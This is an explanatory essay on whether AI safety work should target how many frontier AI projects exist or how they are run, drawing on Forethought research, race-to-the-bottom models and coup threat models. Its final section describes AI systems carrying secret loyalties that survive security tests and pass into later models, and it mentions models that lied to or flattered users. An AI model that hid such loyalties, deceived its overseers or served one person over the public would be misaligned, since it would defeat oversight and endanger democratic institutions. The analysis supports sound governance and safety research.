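# Should AI safety work aim at the number of AI projects or at how they are run?

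## Two ways to influence how advanced AI is developed

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems of their day. Few organisations can afford to train them, and nearly all of those are companies in the United States and China. People in government, research and charitable foundations who want this technology to turn out well can try to influence its development in two broad ways. They can try to change how many organisations build frontier AI and who owns or controls them. Or they can try to make whichever organisations exist safer, harder to steal from and more answerable to outsiders. Both approaches draw on the same pool of money, expertise and political attention, so it matters which does more good.

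A *project* is a company, government body or consortium that trains frontier models from scratch. Training from scratch means doing the pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. A firm that buys access to somebody else's model, tunes it for legal work and sells the result is not a project. *Centralisation* means that a country or bloc of countries has only one project. A country with hundreds of AI firms is centralised if they all build on models from a single project. Strict regulation does not make a country with five projects centralised.

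A *structure intervention* aims to change the number of projects, or their ownership and control. Merging national efforts is the plainest example: a government folds the frontier work of its companies into one national project, or allied governments pool theirs in an international one. Limiting a monopoly pushes the other way. A competition authority might block one frontier developer from buying another, or a law might oblige the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of its older models so that they can stay in the race. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model.)

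A *conduct intervention* aims to make projects safer, more secure or more accountable, however many there are. Outside audits are one example. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that frontier companies give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they could watch safety practices from inside. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman said his company, OpenAI, would follow, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Better protection of model weights is another example, and can range from vetting staff to redesigning the computers that hold the weights.

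Some measures are borderline. If a government buys a large enough stake in a company to steer it, this counts as structure because control changes hands, even though the number of projects stays the same. A rule that a public body must approve each unusually large training run counts as conduct, since the companies keep their owners and their independence.

### Judging whether an intervention is worth the effort

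Three ideas from the planning of charitable and policy work are useful for comparing such different actions.

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which an action should lead to a better outcome. One theory of change for embedded evaluators is that they get real access, notice a dangerous practice, and tell someone with the power to stop it, and the company then changes course. If they have no such person to tell, their access achieves nothing. One for a national merger is that campaigners persuade a government to merge the companies, the merged project is under less pressure to hurry, and its managers spend the spare time on safety. The last step is easy to overlook, but managers could also use that time to build something more powerful.

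*Tractability* is how much a given amount of effort changes an outcome, which is separate from how important the outcome is. Whether the United States has one frontier project or five could matter more than almost anything else this century, but a research institute with a dozen staff might still have almost no influence over it.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. If a group spends two years lobbying for a security standard that companies were about to adopt anyway because they fear theft, its counterfactual impact is close to zero, even if the standard is excellent. Similarly, the counterfactual impact of centralising AI development depends on whether the alternative would have been reckless competition or several companies under decent rules.

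### The Forethought note

The question in its present form comes from *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a research note that Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote for the research organisation Forethought. It was released in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. In its newsletter summary, Forethought explains that the note was written because people had begun to discuss a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb, with little analysis of whether one would be wise.

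Hadshar and Davidson asked what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several, and what people should therefore work towards. They looked at racing between projects, the concentration of power and the security of model weights, and considered which outcomes each might affect. They called the result a rough note and said they were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

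Their firmest conclusion is that it is very unclear whether centralisation would do more good than harm, and they say readers shouldn't feel very confident that it would be good. They think it could raise or lower the risk that AI systems take over, and could make America more or less likely to reach AGI before China. They expect it to reduce the spread of dangerous technology and to concentrate power, but they cannot tell whether either effect would be small or large.

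Hadshar and Davidson then offer a tentative best guess that centralisation is probably net bad, because it would concentrate power. This guess depends partly on how large they think the different dangers are. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (systems whose aims differ from what their developers intended) below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do, and say they have not modelled the trade-off between that danger and the others. A reader who puts the chance at 50 per cent and thinks one careful project would reduce it appreciably could accept most of their reasoning about power and still favour a merger.

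They conclude that effort should go into getting a good version of either structure, not into making a single project more likely, because the gap between good and bad versions "seems much more significant" than the gap between one project and several. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly controlled by a few well-connected people, or an accountable body with real limits on its power. Several projects could operate under clumsy rules that waste time, or under well-targeted ones that prevent disasters. In both cases it is easy to tell which version is better, even though it is hard to say whether one project is better than several.

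That claim is persuasive, but Hadshar and Davidson support it with contrasting descriptions rather than estimates. It also leaves out tractability, which matters alongside importance when deciding where to direct effort. A wide gap between good and bad versions makes the choice of version important, but moving a project from bad to good may still be impossible, or no easier than changing the number of projects.

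The note uses "western" to mean mostly American. It counts Google DeepMind, which began in London, as effectively an American company because most of its data centres are in the United States, and it assumes that AGI will arrive too soon for a serious contender to emerge outside the United States and China. The question is therefore how many projects there should be on the American side, with China as the rival. In its view, if western projects were spread over more countries, centralising them would be less likely to happen. It would also bring larger benefits, because a race across borders is harder to regulate, and larger harms, because more power would end up in one place.

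The meaning of "centralisation" is also disputed. A critic commenting on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argued that regulation detailed enough to decide who trains which models, and when, amounts to centralisation. A co-author replied that they meant a single project doing all the pre-training, because their concern about power is sole control of such a powerful technology. A regulator overseeing five companies could veto their plans but would not possess the models the way the owner of the only project would.

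### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

The scope assumptions have held up fairly well. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives standings for late 2026 in which every company at or near the front is American or Chinese. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one score. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all score between the two. A small part of that gap comes from tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added when it changed its method.

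China also has several projects. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* divides them into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of startups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them publish their best models for anyone to download. 80,000 Hours puts their best systems about six and a half months behind the American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch's figure of about seven months and adds a guess of two more months, because American companies often keep their strongest models internal for months before releasing them.

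El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, however, describes China as closing the gap fast and ahead on some measures. It cites Moonshot's Kimi K3, which in July nearly matched Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the price. Businessweek also had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, which cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. Most of the seven scored full marks for function, so the exercise is much better evidence about price than about which model is the most capable. The estimates of half a year or somewhat more look better founded on capability, but the Chinese projects are much closer rivals on cost and on how many users they can reach than those estimates suggest.

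The US and Chinese governments are becoming more involved in AI companies. President Trump told TIME that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His administration reportedly also plans to name more than two dozen AI "national champions" and help them sell abroad (Stan 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). In China, some of the most powerful state-backed institutions joined a funding round of nearly $16 billion for DeepSeek (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). Over about eighteen months, Beijing has also set up national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures (Wang, *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*). Ownership and control can therefore shift while the number of projects stays the same. These measures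 do not centralise AI development, since the Chinese money supports many firms and the American plan would favour a couple of dozen.

### Pace is a separate variable

Much of the public argument in the autumn of 2026 was about the speed of AI projects rather than their number or conduct. A slowdown or a pause changes how fast capabilities grow. The number of projects doesn't determine that speed, since five companies under a shared cap on computing power could advance more slowly than a single national project with every chip in the country.

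ChinaTalk defines pacing in a useful way. Limits on how much computing power companies may use, or on how far they let AI automate AI research, count as pacing. Holding a finished model back for six more months of safety tests is a conduct measure instead, because the company can keep building the model's successor in the meantime.

Some of the levels of international agreement that Amodei set out in his September essay would govern conduct, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons or joint testing of models before release. Others would govern pace, such as a "speed limit" on systems that develop improved versions of themselves, or a full pause, which he thinks the hardest to achieve. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs and so make progress slower than it could be. Conduct therefore affects pace. The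 number of projects does too, since pooling all western computing power might speed work up, and the bureaucracy of a merged project might slow it down.

The pace of development can also affect who holds power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that under Amodei's plan a handful of powerful labs in one country would agree on the limits for everyone, The Times of Israel reported. The leading labs would gain influence over the others without any change in the number of projects.

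How much slowing is possible depends partly on the American lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. ChinaTalk sees more room to slow than this suggests, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American ones slowed. Chinese companies gain time by following American ones closely, above all by training their models on the answers of American models (a practice called distillation), and without that help they would trail by an estimated 13 to 14 months. The figure of about 13 months comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which calculated that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones and that, on past trends, this should give them such a lead. The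 institute estimates that distillation wins back about half of it, but this estimate is less certain because there is little experimental evidence. Qian doubts that the number of months decides the matter. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Someone who wants a pause may still support a merger because they think one project is easier to stop than five. That adds a step to their plan, and the step may well fail. A government that founds a national project to beat China would find it hard to halt that project while it was ahead.

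### The outcomes at stake

The case for caring about the number, conduct or pace of AI projects rests on a few large dangers. One is *loss of control*, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and nobody can stop them any longer. Hadshar and Davidson call it AI takeover, and they think the most valuable time for preventing it is between the arrival of human-level AI and that of AI far beyond human level.

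*Power concentration* means that a small group gains far more power than others can check, in the extreme case through a coup. One route is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that someone trains into an AI system so that it serves a particular person or group. Such a system could pass every ordinary test and still act on behalf of that person or group at a critical moment.

Proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities, is a different worry. Too many people could get AI that helps them do great damage, for instance by designing a pathogen, either because someone steals model weights or because developers publish them. If Chinese projects trail American ones by half a year and keep publishing most of their best models, anyone with enough computers may soon be able to do what only a few American companies can do today.

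The note gives the least attention to war between states. It mentions only the possibility that China would respond to American centralisation by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A blockade could easily turn into a war, and a state that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage from AI has a motive to act before that happens.

An action that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. A merged national project might be harder to steal from but easier for a president to seize. Forethought describes a choice between a world where America is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, and a world where both outcomes are less likely. Hadshar and Davidson do not claim to know how to make that tradeoff.

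## How the number of projects affects racing and safety effort

Testing a frontier model takes weeks, and research on keeping it under control uses staff and computers that could be building its successor. A project with a rival one month behind may lose its lead by doing this work, so it has a reason to skip some of it, while a project with no rivals can accept the delay. This is the simplest argument for having fewer projects. It is hard to test on real companies, so much of the research on it is mathematical.

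### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of the n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

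A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but not much if they range from 0 to 10.

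The teams settle in a Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The calculation is easiest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team also runs an extra risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if that number exceeds 1.

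When each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/k, where k = en − e + 1. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its capability lead over the runner-up. Safety is again capped at 1 in both cases. Averaging over the teams' randomly assigned capabilities gives these risks.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
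|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ e |

Suppose two teams with full enmity (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.0, where the maximum is 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, k is 2, so they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.5. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.8 and 0.5, so the stronger team wins, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team would drop all its precautions for a chance of winning. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to limit its safety level to its lead of 0.6, which doubles the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

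A third team changes the average risks as follows, with enmity still at 1.

| Teams and maximum capability | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Three teams, μ = 2 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 53.1% |
| Two teams, μ = 6 | 0% | 3.7% | 15.7% |
| Three teams, μ = 6 | 0% | 3.1% | 22.3% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that an extra team raises the risk when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and when they know everybody's. The exception is that if teams know nobody's capability and μ is high enough, the risk stays at zero. When teams know only their own capability, an extra team raises the risk at low μ and lowers it at high μ. In the example with full enmity, adding a third team to two lowers the risk once μ passes about 5. This happens because only low-capability teams cut corners in this version,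 and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams.

They concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the best way to reduce the number of teams. Splitting teams up would help only in special situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other.

The model doesn't cover a lone team, however, and setting the number of teams to one in its formulas gives meaningless results. Under its assumptions, a lone team would choose complete safety because it would win no matter how many precautions it took. Real monopolists can be careless, overconfident or in a hurry for reasons other than competition. Anyone who uses the model to argue for a single project is therefore assuming that the project's managers will be careful, which is the main thing they need to prove.

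### Luck, transparency and rising danger

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts this model to two rival states and lets luck decide part of the outcome. Each state has a net performance k, which is its capability minus its safety. State i beats state j with probability exp(mkᵢ)/(exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose k is higher by 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 99 per cent of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the probability that the state with the higher k wins approaches 100 per cent, as in the 2013 model.

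More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model, because cutting safety a little greatly improves the odds of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities can reduce competition between states that find they are far apart, but it leads states that find they are nearly level to cut safety drastically. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public knowledge safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Outside evaluators who reveal how far ahead each project is might therefore make most races safer, but make a race more dangerous if a small lead decides the outcome.

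A newer version of the model also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the eventual loser's conduct affects safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This version fits AI companies better than the older one, since a company in third place can also lose control of a model.

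Theorists disagree about whether danger alone slows a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. The firms race for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), however, the growth of the risk restrains firms, but its level does not. A firm that already faces severe danger has little future to protect, so a bit more danger barely deters it.

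In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified AI race often developed unsafely, even when they bore substantial risk themselves. High risk changed the circumstances in which they did so but did not stop them. Their position in the race, aggressive early moves and opponents' responses to those moves also influenced their behaviour. These results fit the theory well, but a game cannot show how much safety work a company with regulators, lawyers and a reputation would give up.

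*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also reports the closest result on the number of projects, which is by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If an industry has a fixed pool of resources, fragmentation shifts them towards speed. So there is decent theoretical support for the claim that fewer western projects would mean less racing between them, but little indication of how much less. Forethought points out that teams inside one project may race each other, and that regulation could restrain several projects without merging them.

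### One race in the West and another with China

Merging every American company into a single project would end the race among them, but the race with China would continue. The merger would also change that race, and this effect could outweigh the benefit of ending the domestic one.

Under the 2013 formulas, a modest rise in hostility can cancel the benefit of removing a competitor. Suppose two western projects and one Chinese project compete with an enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability of 2 and public capabilities. The chance of disaster is 31.6 per cent. If the western projects merge and enmity stays the same, it falls to 22.9 per cent. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into one between states and enmity rises to 1, the chance is 41.7 per cent. The merger reduces the risk only if enmity stays below roughly 0.72. These percentages are not forecasts, and the model crudely gives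 all rivals the same enmity.

According to Forethought, a merger might instead ease the race with China. Pooling computing power would speed up western development and lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down when AI systems become dangerous.

Pooling computers would probably help, but Forethought gives no estimate of the gain and expects bureaucracy and lost innovation to reduce it. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's forum post argued that nuclear fusion research slowed sharply after the field centralised around one type of reactor, the tokamak. Others replied that better magnets, electronics and manufacturing explain the recent revival, so fusion may have been too hard in the 1960s. The Manhattan Project is also a poor test of centralisation, since hardly anyone in the West was building a bomb before it began. Neither case shows how centralisation would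 affect five well-funded companies that already exist.

Suppose the merger speeds up progress by 20 per cent and China starts seven months behind, in line with Epoch's estimate. After two years, the merged project has made as much progress as it would have made in 28.8 months at the old pace. If China's pace doesn't change, the gap grows from 7 months to 11.8. If China also speeds up by 20 per cent, it stays behind by what used to be 7 months of progress, which it can now make in under six. Both sides would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The value of the merger therefore depends heavily on China's response.

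A longer lead should make the leader more careful. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the leader's safety is directly proportional to its lead. Forethought adds that a longer lead is more likely to have this effect if the winner takes all and both sides are rational and judge the lead correctly.

The laggard may react differently. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is fairly close behind is willing to use the technology early despite the risk, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. China's projects trail by about half a year and can still compete. If relations are bad enough, a somewhat longer American lead might therefore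 make Chinese developers more reckless, while an enormous lead might persuade them to give up.

The least certain step in this argument is that the leading project would choose to slow down. Forethought accepts that merging projects to beat China could make a pause politically harder, even with a bigger lead, because it would reinforce the idea that the country must win a race.

### How China might respond

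Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that China would speed up and try harder to steal model weights. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence about how Beijing makes such decisions. They acknowledge they could be wrong, because China might lack the computing power to respond. That is a serious possibility, given the roughly sixteenfold American advantage in computing power.

RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expected the race to intensify as part of the wider rivalry between the United States and China. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, merging western projects is riskier than it looks, because it might provoke a race that has not properly begun.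 The idea is already public, since in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Rendall and colleagues warn that America might lose such a race, that the race might lead to war, and that both countries might lose control of what they build. They are fairly cautious about the risk of war because, although states have attacked rivals in the past to prevent a decisive shift in power, leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They expect the risk to grow if one side can see that the other's AI is rapidly improving itself, and they think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

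Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the choice two countries face as a table of payoffs. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advocates of racing underrate its dangers, and they reduce each country's payoff from 2 to 1 if both race.

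That change makes the outcome worse but leaves the dilemma in place, because a payoff of 1 is still better than 0. The dilemma would end only if a country did worse when both raced than when it let its rival race alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that this may well be so if the risks include human extinction, and they are unsure whether a country should race even when it is certain its rival will. They rely more on the claim that each side can influence the other. If American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely, the two countries' choices are not independent.

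They also doubt how much a project would gain by winning the race. A decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, may require being many steps ahead, while rivals can catch up by copying, theft or sabotage. Faster development also makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next arrives. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little value to a project under too much competitive pressure to stop when it finds one.

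These arguments apply to any government that puts speed first, however many projects it has. They count against a merger to the extent that its purpose is to beat China. Most of them would not apply to a merger based on a promise of restraint, though such a promise would be hard to keep and even harder for Beijing to believe.

### Each project as a draw from an urn

Aaron Scher, in a comment under Davidson and Hadshar's post, gives a reason besides racing to worry about the number of projects. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains good AIs and misaligned ones. More projects means more draws, and one bad draw could be catastrophic. He would therefore draw as rarely as possible, inspect each ball carefully, and use the good ones to improve the contents of the urn before drawing again.

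If each project takes one independent 5 per cent risk of a bad outcome, the chance of at least one bad outcome across n projects is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5 per cent for one project, 14.3 per cent for three and 26.5 per cent for six, even if no project hurries. Racing would add to the total by making each risk larger and encouraging projects to take more of them.

But independence is a strong assumption. Frontier companies use similar training methods and read much of the same research, so a flaw that ruins one project may well ruin the others. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that a common flaw causes disaster everywhere, and each project also has a separate risk of about 2.1 per cent. A lone project still faces a total risk of about 5 per cent, but each extra project adds much less risk than it would if the risks were fully independent.

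| How the 5% risk arises | One project | Two | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in each project | 5.0% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Partly from a common flaw | 5.0% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| Entirely from a common flaw | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

By the same rough calculation, cutting six independent projects to three lowers the risk from 26.5 to 14.3 per cent, while keeping all six and halving the risk in each lowers it to 14.1 per cent. But if the risk comes entirely from a flaw the projects share, closing some of them doesn't reduce it, while halving the chance of that flaw halves the risk. Anyone who expects the projects to fail together therefore has a good reason to prefer better safety methods to fewer projects.

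The calculation also assumes that a merged project would be as safe as an ordinary company. If hurrying to beat China raised its risk to 15 per cent, it would be slightly more dangerous than three independent companies combined, at 5 per cent each. A single project can also train many dangerous models, so a merger reduces their number only if the project's managers then limit how many they train.

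### One good project among several

Scher's conclusion depends on his view that attack is easier than defence. He argues that humans die easily and give in to threats, and that engineered diseases and autonomous weapons seem to favour the attacker. He doesn't think it would help much if a well-behaved AI arrived three months before a misaligned one.

Davidson replied that one good project might make the others safer. It could find a way to align powerful AI and share the method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods lead to AIs that seek power, or show that a careful company can still make money. Other companies would then find it harder to claim that safety is impossible. He said he would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it.

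The single project ends well 40 per cent of the time. The world with five projects ends well only if the two that find a solution can protect everyone from the three that don't. The disagreement is about how likely that is, and Davidson's preference is right if the chance is above 40 per cent.

Scher gave a 75 per cent chance that a shared alignment solution would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for convincing evidence of danger and 20 per cent for best practices. But he doubted that a company would give such valuable knowledge to its competitors. If strong evidence of danger led a government to stop the other companies, he would count that as centralisation.

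Hadshar also argued that more projects means more attempts at alignment, so it isn't obvious that going from one project to two or three is harmful. She is more worried about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one surrounded by powerful, well-behaved systems. Flaws that the projects share weaken both sides of this dispute, because they make extra projects less dangerous but also make it less likely that one turns out well when the others fail.

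For current systems and those of the next few years, Davidson expects the benefit of one good project to far outweigh the harm from one bad one. Once AI can design weapons that could end the world, he thinks a single bad project might matter more. This seems the most convincing reading of the exchange, because others need time to respond when a project fails, and they are more likely to have it if the system is weak. It suggests that having several projects is most useful while AI is still weak enough for people to learn from mistakes.

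### Whether rivals push each other to be safer

Davidson and Hadshar expect races to the top to partly offset races to the bottom. Companies might examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Davidson and Hadshar give no data for this, and the record since then is mixed at best.

Scher commented on Davidson and Hadshar's post that he had seen no race to the top on safety in the previous year. He said companies had published research on how models work, but had shared little that would directly improve a competitor's products. Companies had faced pressure to publish safety policies, but he thought the policies were weak, and some frontier developers had none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligent systems in 2024, and cite a report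 that the company never gave the team the computing power it had promised.

Scher later noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including him, had switched to these models because they were more capable. However, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, which suggests that companies respond to faults people notice. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is an example of one company following another towards more safety, though the promise requires little of OpenAI until the evaluators arrive.

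Competition may not make AI safer, even where it makes flights or operations safer. Customers can only reward safety they can see. Plane crashes are public, so passengers can avoid the airline responsible, and patients can compare hospitals if somebody publishes death rates. A misaligned AI may give no such warning, because behaving well in daily use would help keep its aims hidden. Unsafe airlines and hospitals also harm mainly their own customers, whereas an AI that escapes control endangers people who never chose the company that built it.

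Scher compared safe AI to products labelled for their maker's social and environmental record. From a quick look at the research, he thought such labels have a small but noticeable effect on what people buy. Davidson objected that buyers gain nothing personally from those labels but would benefit from an AI that doesn't betray them. He conceded that few people could check a company's safety claims themselves, but thought many would trust a regulator or a public institute that had done so. On that view, a race to the top works only with outside testing, so the benefit of having several projects depends partly on efforts to change how projects are run.

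The evidence on lying models changed Davidson's mind a little, and other conversations left him more worried about racing. He doubted that a typical government project would do much better, though a well-designed one under responsible people might. His later view was that two projects are probably better than either one or six. He reached this view by judgement rather than calculation, but it fits the theory reasonably well. Going from six projects to two removes most of the extra draws from the urn and some of the pressure to hurry, while going down to one removes the only western competitor that could expose a failing project or offer a safer alternative.

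## How the number of projects affects concentration of power and theft of models

Competitors can expose corrupt projects as well as careless ones. Few people outside the frontier companies understand the models well enough to notice that a developer has tampered with one. The outsiders best placed to notice work for the developer's rivals, which would also gain from exposing it. After a merger, they would all work for the same project, and Forethought lists this loss of outside scrutiny among the ways in which centralisation would concentrate power. The merged project would also have more chips, money and talent than any company does now. Because customers would have no alternative, it would have less need to prove that its models serve the public rather than their developer.

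Competition also spreads access to good models. A company with rivals has to sell them soon and fairly cheaply, or its customers leave, while a project without rivals can keep its best models to itself. Forethought thinks this access matters a lot because future systems may greatly increase what a person or an organisation can do. For example, a newspaper or an opposition party with a model nearly as good as the government's could check official claims and look for harmful provisions hidden in a draft law, which it might miss with a model two years older.

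This benefit is smaller for the capabilities that would help most with seizing power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect developers to withhold advanced hacking and weapons research from the public for safety reasons, and competing companies would have the same reasons. In these fields, having several projects helps because more than one organisation has a powerful system, even if none sells it.

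A merged project would probably also be closer to the US government. Forethought expects officials to work closely with frontier projects however many there are, but a president with limited time can follow one project more closely than five. This closeness would give the project access to state resources and make the project and the government less able to check each other. It is hard to judge how much this would add to the concentration of power. A president can also pressure five companies if they all depend on federal contracts, though any one of them could refuse and make the demand public.

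Lawmakers could require a single project to sell access widely and operate independently of the White House. Forethought objects that a later government could drop these rules, whereas competing companies must sell access to survive.

### From concentrated power to a coup

Davidson and his co-authors describe how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. They have in mind systems that beat the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and persuasion. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, so their work describes what such a person could do but gives little indication of how likely a coup is.

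Past coups needed human cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to march and officials can resign, as the US attorney general and his deputy did in 1973 when President Nixon ordered them to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle if they obeyed one person, even if nobody had trained them for a coup. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. The army rushes to deploy them because a foreign power is doing the same, and in some situations they will carry out an illegal order.

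This danger depends mainly on how armies and ministries instruct their machines, so it exists with one project or ten. But if one project supplies every machine, whoever corrupts its models could control them all. Buying from several suppliers helps only if the uncorrupted machines can respond in time. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

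A secret loyalty in an AI model could defeat even a government that instructs its machines well. In the scenario that most worries Davidson and colleagues, a chief executive first replaces human engineers with AI systems that obey only him. He tells them to hide a loyalty to him in the next generation of models, and that generation hides it in the one after. Eventually the army buys a model with the same loyalty, and the model passes the security tests. Such a model would be far more useful to him than one with a simple backdoor, which misbehaves only on a few preselected inputs, because it would serve his interests in situations he had not foreseen.

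In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to train a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. The known ways of training a model to deceive took a lot of technical work, and the deception was easy to discover. They expect automation to remove the employees who might notice. Detection should improve too, and auditors who can inspect the training data may find a loyalty that they would never catch by questioning the model. But if one project is far ahead, nobody outside it may have good enough tools. A rival of similar ability could supply both the experts and the models for an audit, which makes secret loyalties the strongest reason to want more than one project. However, Forethought concedes that a fierce race would also make it easier for a chief executive to excuse missing checks.

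Exclusive access to powerful AI systems would help someone plotting to seize power even if the army and civil service used no AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run between one million and ten billion AI workers, each equal to a human. Many employees currently need the strongest models for their research, so many people know what those models can do. Once AI does the research, a few executives could keep access to themselves, and a head of state could demand it on grounds of national security. If there were several projects of similar strength, others would have comparable systems they could use to resist.

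*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a hypothetical scenario that combines all of this. The US government founds a single project in 2030 and gives its director broad authority. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. Outside organisations can't detect this loyalty because they have all fallen behind the project. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House. The scenario requires many things to go wrong in a row, but it illustrates that people other than politicians could abuse a national project.

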